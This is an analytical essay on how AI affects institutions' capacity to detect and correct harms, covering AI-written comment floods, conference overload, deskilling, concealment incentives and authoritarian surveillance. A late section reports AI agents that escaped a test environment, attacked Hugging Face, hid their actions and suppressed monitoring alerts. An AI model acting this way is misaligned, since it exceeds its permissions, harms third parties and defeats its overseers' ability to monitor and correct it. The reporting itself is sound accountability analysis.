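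Concealed or slow harms tend to produce small groups of victims, more like the bank customers than the crowds of November. Fifty families with sick children, for example, are easy to identify and visit one at a time. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) suggests that everyone else may suffer too. Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they installed digital surveillance systems and found that arrests of activists rose and spending on public services fell. Xu's explanation is that when a government can identify its most determined opponents, it has less need to keep the rest of the population content.

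## Whether AI weakens or strengthens the capacity to respond

A government that wants to correct a harm can still fail because its staff cannot get through the letters, applications and records they need to read. AI increases the volume of this material, but it also helps staff read it faster. Which effect is larger depends on the institution and the step of the correction chain.

### A queue that stops moving

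Offices that must read whatever the public sends have always relied on the effort of writing to limit how much they receive. That limit was weak even before AI. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recount that after the 2020 American election, activists sent so many public records requests to places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, that officials had to leave election work to look for documents. A language model removes most of the remaining effort, because one person can now ask it for 500 polite letters that each make a slightly different point. Calling the supposed senders and checking their claims still takes about as long as it did before.

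Suppose the health authority near the leaking tank has two officers who can answer 180 letters a week between them. They can keep up with 170 letters a week, but if 300 arrive each week, the backlog grows by 120 a week and reaches about 6,200 after a year. If the doctor's letter about six liver patients arrived then, it would wait about eight months before anyone opened it.

The doctor waits just as long whether the extra letters to the council come from the firm, which wants the delay, or from worried residents who each used a chatbot to write one. But the remedies differ. Most residents would happily fill in one short form instead, while a firm that wanted delay would get round a limit on letters by using more names.

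Some of the growth is a side effect. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes Objector, a British service that scans planning applications and writes objections to them. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a plan near their home. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examines a surge in Americans filing federal civil suits without a lawyer and looks for signs of AI drafting in their complaints. Each suit takes up a judge's time, but some may come from injured people who would once have given up before filing.

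### Twenty thousand emails about gas heaters

The best-documented recent case of mass comments involves the agency that regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have shifted sales from gas heaters to electric heat pumps and, by the agency's estimate, saved about 2,500 lives. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules, though most of its agenda items attract fewer than ten. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the board sent the proposals back to a committee without setting a date to reconsider them.

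The comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. Matt Klink had hired the company. He is a consultant at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility. Staff at the agency noticed that several messages under different names came from one email address, and that one message thanked the agency's director for opposing a rule his staff had written. They contacted 172 supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent their letters and three knew nothing about them.

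Only five people replied, and three said their letters were unauthorised. Even if those five were typical, the true share of unauthorised letters could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The agency said it could draw no firm conclusion. Sending the letters was quick, but months later nobody could say how many were real.

CiviClick's chief executive denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The leading example of an AI flood may therefore have involved no AI. It is also unclear how much the letters mattered. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the letters almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said they made a "massive difference", though in a sponsored article advertising his methods. The gas utility and its allies had also been urging mayors to oppose the rules. The result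 would have been reversed if two board members had changed sides, so a small influence could have been enough.

Something similar happened near San Francisco, where ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments submitted in their names. A group accused of using AI, which had received $150,000 from Chevron, claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying a phase-out of gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes (Green, 2026, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*).

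California responded with a law under which an AI system does not count as a "person" who may request public records or comment at public meetings. The Secretary of State added it to the state's statutes on 30 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). Two civil liberties groups had objected that the bill hindered real participants and did little about fraud. The second objection looks right for the Los Angeles case, because those letters carried people's names. The Assembly committee had proposed addressing this directly with an amendment making it illegal to pretend that a real person had contacted the government.

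### Counting letters or reading them

Federal agencies in the United States receive far more comments than the Los Angeles board, and large numbers alone seem to influence them less. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collects 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Mass campaigns were common well before chatbots. A single 2017 proceeding on internet regulation drew about 25 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student produced with simple software.

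Spangher and colleagues grouped near-identical comments, then used language models to pick out the claims in the remaining comments and match them to the agencies' replies and final rules. About 30 per cent of commenters brought specialised knowledge. Agencies agreed with 25 per cent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 per cent and disagreed with 35 per cent. When a comment matched a provision the agency had added to the final rule, the agency had adopted some of the comment's wording 26 per cent of the time.

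These figures are not what we would expect from a system swamped by junk. Federal agencies must by law respond to significant arguments, but extra copies of the same argument don't add to that duty. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) leaves mass-campaign comments out of its analysis because earlier research found they have little measurable influence on final rules. Volume is probably more effective against an elected council or a part-time board, whose members may assume that 20,000 emails represent 20,000 voters. However, the figures do not show how long the good comments were held up, and a flood of comments can cause delay even if it changes no one's mind.

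AI may also reduce what agencies learn from the comments they do read. Spangher and colleagues asked language models to criticise proposed rules and found that only 18 to 30 per cent of the feedback matched points that real commenters had made. The models wrote broadly, with fewer citations and no first-hand detail. Their claims overlapped most with the government's position and least with that of labour unions. The models in the experiment had to think of criticisms themselves, so a resident who supplied the facts would get a better letter. But if the resident asked only for "a letter about the water", the health authority might receive a page on the importance of clean water that doesn't mention the smell in the kitchen.

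### Twice as many papers

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. The public list for STOC 2027 has 1,665. There is no sign that anyone set out to overwhelm the conference.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI tools have made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. An author may then be unable to answer questions about the paper, and the 99 members of the programme committee may have too many papers to discuss properly. The 1,665 papers come to about 17 per member, compared with 8 if there had been 800. The committee had expected between 1,200 and 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, has also grown, from 12,000 submissions for 2025 to 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for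 2027.

The rules for STOC 2027 limit each author to five papers, end anonymous submission and make every paper public. Authors and reviewers may use AI, but authors must disclose any substantial use. An author must also record a 20- to 30-minute talk explaining the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers do not have to watch the talk, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching a 25-minute video for every paper on the list would take almost 700 hours.

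The video restores some of the effort that AI removed, in a form that AI cannot easily supply. It also brings the process closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, because a named person has to explain the work to people who will judge it. Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) supports the check but warns that judging the talks could hurt authors who are not native English speakers, and that the limit of five could hurt students whose supervisor publishes a lot. ICLR allows 20 papers per author, but only one for people who have never published at a major conference in the field.

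It is too early to know whether the rules work, since the number of papers doubled despite them and nobody knows how high it would have gone without them. The increase is also not harmful in itself, because many of the papers may contain real advances that benefit the field, even if they make more work for referees.

A health authority could not copy these rules easily. It might require everyone who complains to spend ten minutes on the telephone. That would be easy for most residents and hard for a firm that had invented 500 of them, but it would also be hard for people who are very ill, deaf or working two jobs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect overloaded agencies to adopt such barriers anyway, and expect them to favour people with the time and money to get past them. The barriers could then keep victims out long after the flood of complaints had ended.

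### Errors that nobody is left to catch

An office with no backlog can still lose the ability to notice mistakes. Kasneci and Kasneci describe how AI can damage the checks that would have caught its own errors. In "uncertainty laundering", one of the mechanisms they describe, a weakly supported result loses its caveats as it passes into a polished document. For example, a chemist might write that two samples weakly suggest the railway yard is the source but that more are needed. If an AI summary then names the yard as the likely source, a prosecutor who reads only the summary has no reason to ask for more samples. In "legitimacy laundering", a system cites real documents that do not support its conclusion, and readers trust the citations without checking them.

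These errors resemble good work, so people tend to overlook them. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that when reviewers approve nearly everything unchanged, the approval rate cannot show whether the system is very good or the review is a formality. They suggest planting known errors among the cases and recording how many the reviewers find. An agency could start doing this next month at little cost.

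Their paper synthesises other work and does not measure lost skill itself, but medicine offers some direct evidence. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help them spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent of the time afterwards. The fall appeared within months, but the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of it.

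Losing a skill to AI matters a great deal when the AI system may have caused the harm, because an investigation then needs people who can do the work without it. The loss matters less when a tool always works and everyone can use it. Few people regret, for example, that calculators have made clerks worse at long division.

### When models learn from a public they have influenced

*AI Contagion in Social Networks* (Bos and Bosi, 2026) analyses a society-wide loop in which people pick up errors from AI and pass them to one another, and developers then train the next models partly on what people have written. It examines when a small error fades and when it keeps growing.

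Take all the error in circulation at one time. Some of it spreads from person to person, and some returns to people through AI. People catch or forget a part of both, and somebody may filter a part of what AI produces before it reaches the public. If the amount left after one round is larger than the amount at the start, errors grow without limit in the model, however small they were. If it is smaller, they die out. As a formula, errors grow when

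(1 − c) × [(1 − a) × s + a × (1 − f)] > 1

Here *a* is the share of people's information that comes from AI, *s* is how much an error multiplies as people share it, *c* is the share of errors that people catch or forget, and *f* is the share of AI's errors that somebody filters out.

With invented values of 30 per cent for *a*, 1.5 for *s*, 20 per cent for *c* and no filtering, the left side is 1.08 and errors grow. Filtering out half of the AI's errors lowers it to 0.96. Raising the share of errors that people catch from 20 to 30 per cent, without filtering, lowers it to about 0.95. In this example, a modest increase in public scepticism has about the same effect as a demanding rule for developers.

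In Bos and Bosi's model, heavier reliance on AI cannot start runaway growth by itself, although they present it as a source of danger. If sharing does not multiply errors, so that *s* is 1 or less, the total can never exceed 1, whatever the AI does. If sharing does multiply them, getting more information from AI lowers the total, because the model's AI repeats the errors it has learned while people amplify them. Raising *a* from 30 to 60 per cent in the example also brings the total down to 0.96. Reliance on AI could still start runaway growth by changing the other quantities, for instance if agents share a rumour faster than people would, or if people who trust their assistants stop checking. Kasneci and Kasneci worry about the second possibility.

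The model is purely theoretical, and nobody has measured its quantities for a real society. It also treats all errors alike, although a false belief about a solvent might disappear from most of a country and still last for years in the one town where it does damage.

### Talking people out of false beliefs

A model's ability to argue for a firm can also be used to argue against a falsehood. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A language model then answered those reasons in a three-round conversation. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. A professional fact-checker examined a sample of the model's claims and found almost all true.

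Across nine trials of conversations meant to correct false beliefs, belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If beliefs follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to being more sceptical than about 67 per cent of it. Few other methods work as well, and a conversation costs almost nothing. A patient with a liver complaint who believes that a virus is going round could ask an AI about it at midnight and get a response to her particular reasons for believing it.

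There are two obstacles. First, people have to want the conversation, and the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues showed how rarely a subject comes up when researchers don't pay people to discuss it. The only people who might ask are those who already doubt the official story. Second, the model needs good evidence. Historians and engineers have examined the famous conspiracy theories for decades, but until someone samples the wells, the evidence about the solvent is only in the firm's files.

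A firm can use the same models to spread doubt. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to invent information, it did not become more convincing, so honest campaigners at least don't start at a disadvantage to dishonest ones.

### Finding what people want to hide

Software that detects AI-written text makes many mistakes on single messages, but a campaign consists of many messages that can be analyzed together. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) tested this approach by mixing GPT-written messages into real social media streams and running several detectors on them. Combining the detectors' results across time, users and topics revealed clear patterns from the small planted campaigns.

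Combining a detector's verdicts on many posts gives stronger evidence than a single verdict. Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of AI-written posts but also 10 per cent of posts by people. One flagged post proves very little. Now suppose 40 accounts each post about the town's water within an hour. If all 40 are human, the detector should flag about four of the posts. If it flags 30, chance is not a believable explanation. This assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent, which they may not be, since posts by 40 real residents who copied a campaign group's template would also look alike.

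Grimme also applied the method to posts from the 2024 American presidential election and found growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This result is less certain than the first because the researchers had no list of planted messages to check it against. A similar method could restore the 120 residents' majority on the town's forum if the platform gives researchers the posts.

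AI can also uncover physical activity. In *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues used it to find ships in five years of satellite images, far more images than people could have searched by eye. About three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems. Many of them were breaking no law, but governments now know where to look. Like the radiation monitors in Sweden, the satellites do not need the consent of the people they observe.

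Journalists have also begun to use AI to find evidence. In 2023 The New York Times trained software to search satellite images of southern Gaza for craters left by 2,000-pound bombs. Reporters checked the results by hand, so they could vouch for each of the more than 200 craters they identified in an area where Israel had told civilians to go for safety.

Automated auditing can go badly wrong without that last step. The Dutch tax authority used software that rated parents' risk of childcare benefit fraud and counted foreign nationality as a risk factor. Officials wrongly demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. As with Horizon, a system meant to catch wrongdoers directed the correction chain at innocent people.

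### The optimistic case

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues more broadly that AI could improve how societies work out what is true. Most of what people know about the world reaches them through many other people, and checking it is slow, dull work that rarely gets done. AI could do that work cheaply. Readers might see where any claim came from and how often its author had been right. Knowledge that now stays within a small group of experts could reach whoever needs it. For example, a village doctor with six unusual cases might learn within minutes which industrial solvents cause them.

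If such tools spread, people would gain less from deception because more people would catch it. Forethought thinks improvement could then lead to further improvement, because people who reason well can recognise and demand better tools, and models trained on more accurate writing would be more accurate. Some tools may inherently favour honesty, since a document's history is harder to fake than the document itself.

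Forethought gives equal space to the opposite outcome, and its argument for that outcome bears on premise 2. Degrading what a society knows used to require willing accomplices, and fewer people would help as the distortion got worse, but AI could do their work instead. Societies have also adapted to earlier kinds of deception, but only as fast as people and institutions could change, which may be too slow this time. Forethought concludes that either outcome is possible and that early choices matter a great deal.

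The case for improvement is more about tools that could exist than tools people already use. Its strongest support is that the parts of such tools work separately, as the fishing vessels and the conversations about conspiracy theories show. The history of social media also gives some reason to doubt that people would choose accurate tools over flattering ones.

### Checking, access and records

AI helps an overloaded institution most when a machine can check the work as well as produce it. A computer can check a proof written in a formal language, so a thousand such proofs need not overwhelm mathematicians. Much of STOC's remaining difficulty is deciding which results are interesting and whether their authors understand them. Even so, STOC offered authors an automated AI review in 2026, which might catch some errors before a referee has to.

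*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies use AI to group public comments by the issues they raise, count form letters as a sign of public feeling, and record how the agency answered each objection. Spangher and colleagues have shown that much of this is feasible. People who checked a sample of the labels produced by their models agreed with 95 per cent of them. At least seven federal agencies already report using AI to help analyse comments.

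But one part of that system, a model that matched comments to provisions, did much better for some agencies than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.73 and 0.81 for four agencies and below 0.1 for six, including the one that regulates food and medicines. Each of those six had at most 25 true matches to test it on, so the low scores are uncertain. They still illustrate a danger for new harms. Because new harms have few earlier examples, a sorting system might put the doctor's letter in a pile with 400 complaints about the taste of the water.

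AI also cannot do every step of an investigation. Suppose a twelve-month investigation consists of four months reading the firm's files, two sampling the wells and six waiting for a hearing. If AI cuts the reading to a week, the investigation still takes more than eight months. And if the firm's lawyers use AI to file twice as many motions, the wait for a hearing may grow by more than the time saved on reading.

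How much each side gains from AI depends on which models the other side has. Forethought expects access to the best systems to be unequal and this to favour abuse. A chemical company can pay for the leading models and for people who know how to use them, while a county health office may have neither, or may have rules against putting patients' records into a commercial service. Downloadable models, which an office could run on its own computers, narrow the gap. At present, a shortage of trained staff is probably a bigger obstacle for such an office than the price of the models.

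AI could help people search a company's records, but only once they have them. The Minnesota tobacco depository held 93 million pages. A person reading a page a minute through every working day would need about 840 years to read them all, and AI could do it in days. This would weaken the old tactic of burying the one important memo in a truckload of paper. But lawyers could have used AI on those files only after a court had forced the companies to release them, which took four decades of lawsuits.

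Where records are public, people can check a great deal without any AI. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) described how anyone could inflate the number of comments shown on the American government's website by claiming that an attached file represented up to 999,999 people. Marcum and Haddad's own test raised one count from 310 to over a million. The press had reported 500,000 comments on a proposed rule that had received about 164,000. The agency removed the question from its form on 4 September, a date Marcum and Haddad worked out from copies of the site's code saved by the Internet Archive. Fujitsu's log of Horizon's errors would also have been easy to search, even in 2005, but the sub-postmasters had no such public archive, and the Post Office did not hand over the records until the sub-postmasters sued.

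## Who would have reasons to delay or misdirect accountability

An organisation that finds damaging records in its own files can release them or, like the Post Office, wait until somebody forces it to. Its choice depends partly on how much it expects to lose in each case.

### When hiding pays

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose the chemical firm discovers its leaking tank before anyone else does. Admitting it now would cost 100. Hiding it costs *k* a year, for lawyers, publicity and keeping staff quiet. Each year there is a chance *q*, the exposure rate, that the leak comes to light anyway, and the firm then pays a penalty *F*. The firm also discounts later costs at a rate *r* a year, because money it has not yet paid can earn a return. The expected cost of hiding is

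F × q / (r + q) + k × (1 + r) / (r + q)

A firm that hides a leak faces a penalty if it is exposed, which counts for less the later it comes, and a yearly cost for as long as the secret lasts. Suppose the penalty is 150, the yearly cost is 5, the chance of exposure is 10 per cent a year and the discount rate is 10 per cent. Hiding the leak then has an expected cost of 102.5, slightly more than admitting it. If AI cut the chance of exposure to 5 per cent a year and the yearly cost to 1, the expected cost of hiding would fall to about 57.

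| Situation | Exposure rate | Yearly cost | Expected cost of hiding | Penalty above which admitting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10% | 5 | 102.5 | 145 |
| AI lowers only the yearly cost | 10% | 1 | 80.5 | 189 |
| AI lowers only the exposure rate | 5% | 5 | 86.7 | 190 |
| AI lowers both | 5% | 1 | 57.3 | 278 |
| AI lowers the yearly cost, but investigators' AI doubles the exposure rate | 20% | 1 | 103.7 | 145 |

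In the last row, concealment is five times cheaper to run than before and still doesn't pay.

The firm is eventually exposed in every row, so much of its gain comes from delaying the penalty. A court could remove that gain by making the penalty grow with the delay. If the penalty rose by 10 per cent a year, the same rate at which the firm discounts it, hiding would cost about 157 even with AI's help. This remedy has a limit, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

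The formula leaves out several things. It counts harm to the residents' livers only through the penalty. Nobody in the firm knows the exposure rate, and a manager who has kept the leak secret for five years may come to underestimate it. The formula includes only two choices, but a real firm could also dig out the tank without telling anyone, or admit only part of the story. Some people would own up even if hiding the leak were to their advantage. The formula also treats the firm as one person, but the manager who decides to hide the leak may have retired by the time the firm has to pay the penalty.

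### Authoritarian rulers and their officials

Dictators have a strong reason to hide failure if their survival depends on looking competent. *How Modern Dictators Survive* (Guriev and Treisman, 2015) argues that it does. In its theory, citizens cannot observe a ruler's competence directly, so they infer it from their own living standards, from propaganda, and from what better-informed people tell them through independent media. They revolt if they conclude that the ruler is incompetent. A ruler exposed as incompetent would therefore lose power, which is a much heavier penalty than a fine.

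But a ruler who silences everyone also stops hearing what is going wrong. In 2009 Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued that dictators let journalists report on bureaucrats because they have few other ways to find out which bureaucrats are failing. A dictator living on oil revenue depends less on a capable bureaucracy and can do without the reports. Egorov and his colleagues found that the press was less free in oil-rich countries, especially undemocratic ones.

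Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, models how much reporting an authoritarian ruler should allow. Exposing local officials improves government, but if too many are exposed, unhappy people everywhere would learn how many others share their grievance and might rise together. Under some conditions, the ruler therefore does best to permit investigations of low-ranking officials and adjust the limit on reporting to the level of social tension. An extension of the model shows why a ruler may tighten control of the press when more information spreads through channels the ruler can't control, such as the internet.

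This suggests that such a regime will fix poisoned wells more readily when the poisoning is limited to one county than when it affects a thousand. News of the wider poisoning is more dangerous to the ruler, though it is also the news people most need to hear.

Local officials have a simpler motive for suppressing a report, because it may end the career of the official it describes even if it helps the ruler. Officials below the top did much of the hiding during the Chinese famine and again during SARS.

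AI could upset this arrangement by giving rulers another way to learn the truth, though Anastasopoulos and Lian doubt that it will (*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, 2026). One reason they give is the number of false positives. If ten people in a million are real threats to a regime and a surveillance system is right 99 per cent of the time, it will flag nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people. Raising the threshold for suspicion would miss real opponents, while lowering it would create new ones among the innocent people flagged. They also argue that officials give the system data that makes them look good. An AI forecaster trained on China's inflated harvest reports for 1958, for example, would have predicted plenty of grain.

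Repression also leaves AI censors with less to learn from, because frightened people reveal less. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. An earlier abstract of Yang's, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI censored less accurately where there was already more censorship. Law, a former Hong Kong legislator and democratic activist, writes in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026) that human reviewers still decide the ambiguous cases. Law also cites an estimate that China spent about 1,332 billion yuan on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget, and says it is unclear whether AI has reduced this spending.

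These arguments are strong for information that has to pass through frightened citizens or ambitious officials, but weaker for information that doesn't. Satellites can estimate a harvest, and sensors can monitor a river, without relying on local officials who have careers to protect. If rulers get enough of their information this way, they will need journalists less and could know about harms that the public doesn't. They would probably correct the harms that threatened them and leave the others. I think this is a more likely use of AI than the perfect police state that Anastasopoulos and Lian rightly reject.

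Rulers would still need people to carry out their orders, and Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem* that a regime's enforcers can shirk or defect. In China, protests over land seizures, unpaid wages and pollution continue despite extensive surveillance, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*.

### Elected leaders

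Voters can remove an elected leader only on certain dates. Suppose a leader faces the same choice as the chemical firm, but has two years left in office and would face no penalty if the harm were exposed later. With the figures for hiding without AI, the expected cost of hiding the harm falls from 102.5 to about 34. The leader would do better by admitting the harm only if the penalty exceeded 550, instead of 145. AI would therefore make little difference to this leader, who would hide the harm without it.

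Few leaders who cannot run again are completely free of accountability. Prosecutors can charge them after they leave, their party has to face the next election, and most care what historians will write. Still, some evidence suggests that leaders behave differently when they cannot run again. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan studied random federal audits of Brazilian towns and reported in 2011 that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less money than those who could not. Their finding concerns theft, though, and a mayor facing re-election might steal less but still have more reason to hide it.

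A leader who can run again has a reason to delay bad news until after the election. In June 1972, burglars working for Richard Nixon's campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices. Nixon helped obstruct the investigation and won 49 states that November, before voters knew the truth. He resigned in August 1974, after it came out.

Governments can also keep secrets when they have no scandal to hide. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would see the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release. In early November The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials may have good reasons, because details of the tests could reveal trade secrets or help attackers find what the testers missed. The refusal doesn't show that any model failed. But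 if a model later did serious harm, outsiders could not easily find out whether the government had seen a warning, and both the government and the developer might prefer to keep that hidden.

With AI, elected governments also face some of the same temptations as dictatorships. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI makes surveillance cheaper and obscures who is accountable for it, and that such authoritarian practices also occur in countries without an authoritarian history.

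### Firms whose products do hidden harm

A firm whose product harms people slowly has perhaps the clearest motive to delay accountability, because it earns money every year the product stays on sale. Cigarette companies showed how long this can go on, and firms still use their argument that the evidence of harm is too weak. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, reports that experts for Meta and YouTube, which were accused in court of designing addictive products, recently testified that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies. The experts may be right, but firms will ask for more research whether their case is good or bad.

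Corporate fraud is a related kind of concealment, and *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, estimates that only about a third of frauds at large American companies come to light in normal times. The estimate is based on the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Andersen's clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the books closely, and the paper compares the frauds that then emerged at these companies with those at others. Accounting fraud leaves a paper trail but doesn't make people sick, so the share of concealed product dangers that come to light could be higher or lower.

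Fear of exposure is a weak deterrent for firms, partly because the people who hide a harm often don't face the consequences. In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars whose ignition switch could slip out of position on the road, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. People at the company had known about problems with the switch for more than a decade. In 2006 an engineer approved a better part but kept the old part number, which confused the company's own investigators for years. GM's compensation fund accepted 124 claims for deaths, and in 2015 the company agreed to pay $900 million to settle a criminal case. The chief executive who had to answer to Congress had started the job only weeks before the recall began.

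An outside lawyer hired by GM found a long record of neglect but no company-wide conspiracy. If investigators had used AI, it might have matched the crash reports to the ignition switch in an afternoon. It might also have helped people avoid blame by writing a plausible alternative explanation for each crash.

Several things discourage firms from delaying or misdirecting accountability. Employees can leak, insurers and customers ask questions, and a rival may pay for the study a firm avoided. Planning a cover-up with a commercial chatbot also leaves records with another company, and a court may order their release. But firms can hire others to do the work, and the accounts that defended Nvidia show how hard it can be to prove who paid.

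### AI developers

AI developers have the same motives as other firms to delay or misdirect accountability, but they also have means that other firms lack. If a developer caused harm, many people would ask its own assistant about it. A developer also holds nearly all the evidence about what its models did, as Fujitsu did for Horizon.

There is some evidence that developers restrict what outsiders learn. In May 2024 Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI soon withdrew the terms. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on the economic damage AI might do, and that an economist had left over this reluctance. An executive told staff that the company should build solutions as well as publish on hard subjects. Outsiders usually can't tell whether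 a company withheld research because it was inconvenient or because it was poor.

However, AI companies have voluntarily disclosed a lot of information. In May 2026 METR published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, sometimes trying to hide what they had done. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all given METR their most capable internal models and extensive unpublished information, which a company mainly interested in concealment would have declined to do.

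In the most closely watched case, OpenAI's models started breaking out of a test environment on 9 July 2026 and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that AI agents had attacked it, but it didn't know whose they were. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own models were responsible. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI said so publicly the next day.

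On that account, OpenAI did not know until 20 July and was open about it within a day. It may still bear some blame for the delay. Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune (2026) he wasn't sure why any leading lab would not constantly monitor its agents' logs. A firm can lower its exposure rate by choosing not to look, and an outsider would find it hard to tell that choice from carelessness.

OpenAI's quick admission also reveals little about what it would do with a harm only it knew about, because Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI and the truth was probably about to come out. Anthropic's conduct is better evidence. After the attack, it searched its own records, found three similar cases involving its models and disclosed them, although it too knew it was under scrutiny.

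In late July OpenAI's president was still declining to answer journalists' questions because the investigation was unfinished, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and two outside research groups all published their findings on 26 August, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three investigators worked at OpenAI over six days, and that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Their findings reflected badly on OpenAI. Roughly 700 agents had taken part, whereas people had previously believed it was one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

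On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him blaming a culture that "prioritises growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", and calling the attack one of "80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it had worked extensively and transparently to address the problem, and that every major lab had identified the same one. The court has not yet decided who is right. The case took about four months to reach a court that could impose consequences, much less time than in the Post Office case.

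The lawsuit could also discourage developers from disclosing problems. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's own announcement that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Bonta also says the full extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because the company is not transparent. If a developer's disclosures are used against it, admitting problems brings a larger penalty, and the next developer may tell METR less. But a promise never to use what companies disclose would let them gain immunity by publishing a blog post. Larger penalties for what a company hid than for what it volunteered, meaning a large gap between 100 and *F*, would avoid both problems.

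### Is talk of catastrophe itself a diversion?

Kayser-Bril accuses AI companies of misdirection that doesn't depend on secrecy. He argues that their executives talk about a future in which their products wipe out civilisation so that politicians will pay less attention to discrimination, deepfakes and other harms that already exist. Cigarette companies, by contrast, responded to bad news by asking for more evidence. In March 2023 some of these AI executives, including Elon Musk, signed a call for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped work. European legislators were then negotiating the AI Act, which threatened the companies' profits. By September the President of the European Commission was repeating the industry's language about extinction and praising its voluntary rules, and a few months later, Kayser-Bril says, she pushed to weaken much of the act.

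Kayser-Bril doubts that anyone planned this at a secret meeting and thinks it more likely that executives noticed that the story worked and kept telling it. This explanation makes the charge more believable but harder to test, because a sincere executive would have given many of the same speeches.

Some people who warn about catastrophe clearly have reasons other than deflecting accountability. Alan Turing said in 1951, decades before companies sold chatbots, that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, still regulated present uses such as hiring and lending. It also placed extra duties on developers of the most capable models, so concern about future risks added to the industry's obligations.

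Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk from AI diverts the public's attention from AI's immediate harms. In their experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025, reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. The immediate harms remained their greater concern throughout. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the charge, but it doesn't settle the matter for legislators, who have limited time for debate, or for the lobbyists who talk to them.

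Companies' actions on the catastrophes they describe reveal more than their speeches. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In 2024, the company opposed a California bill meant to prevent catastrophic AI accidents. It said it preferred federal rules, which may have been its real reason. But whatever its executives believe, a company gets the benefit Kayser-Bril describes if it warns of a distant danger while resisting binding rules on both that danger and present ones.

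### Foreign rivals

A hostile government may want another country to respond slowly to a harm that the government itself did not cause. If the country's power grid has a weakness or its soldiers are falling ill, the country stays weaker while people argue about the cause.

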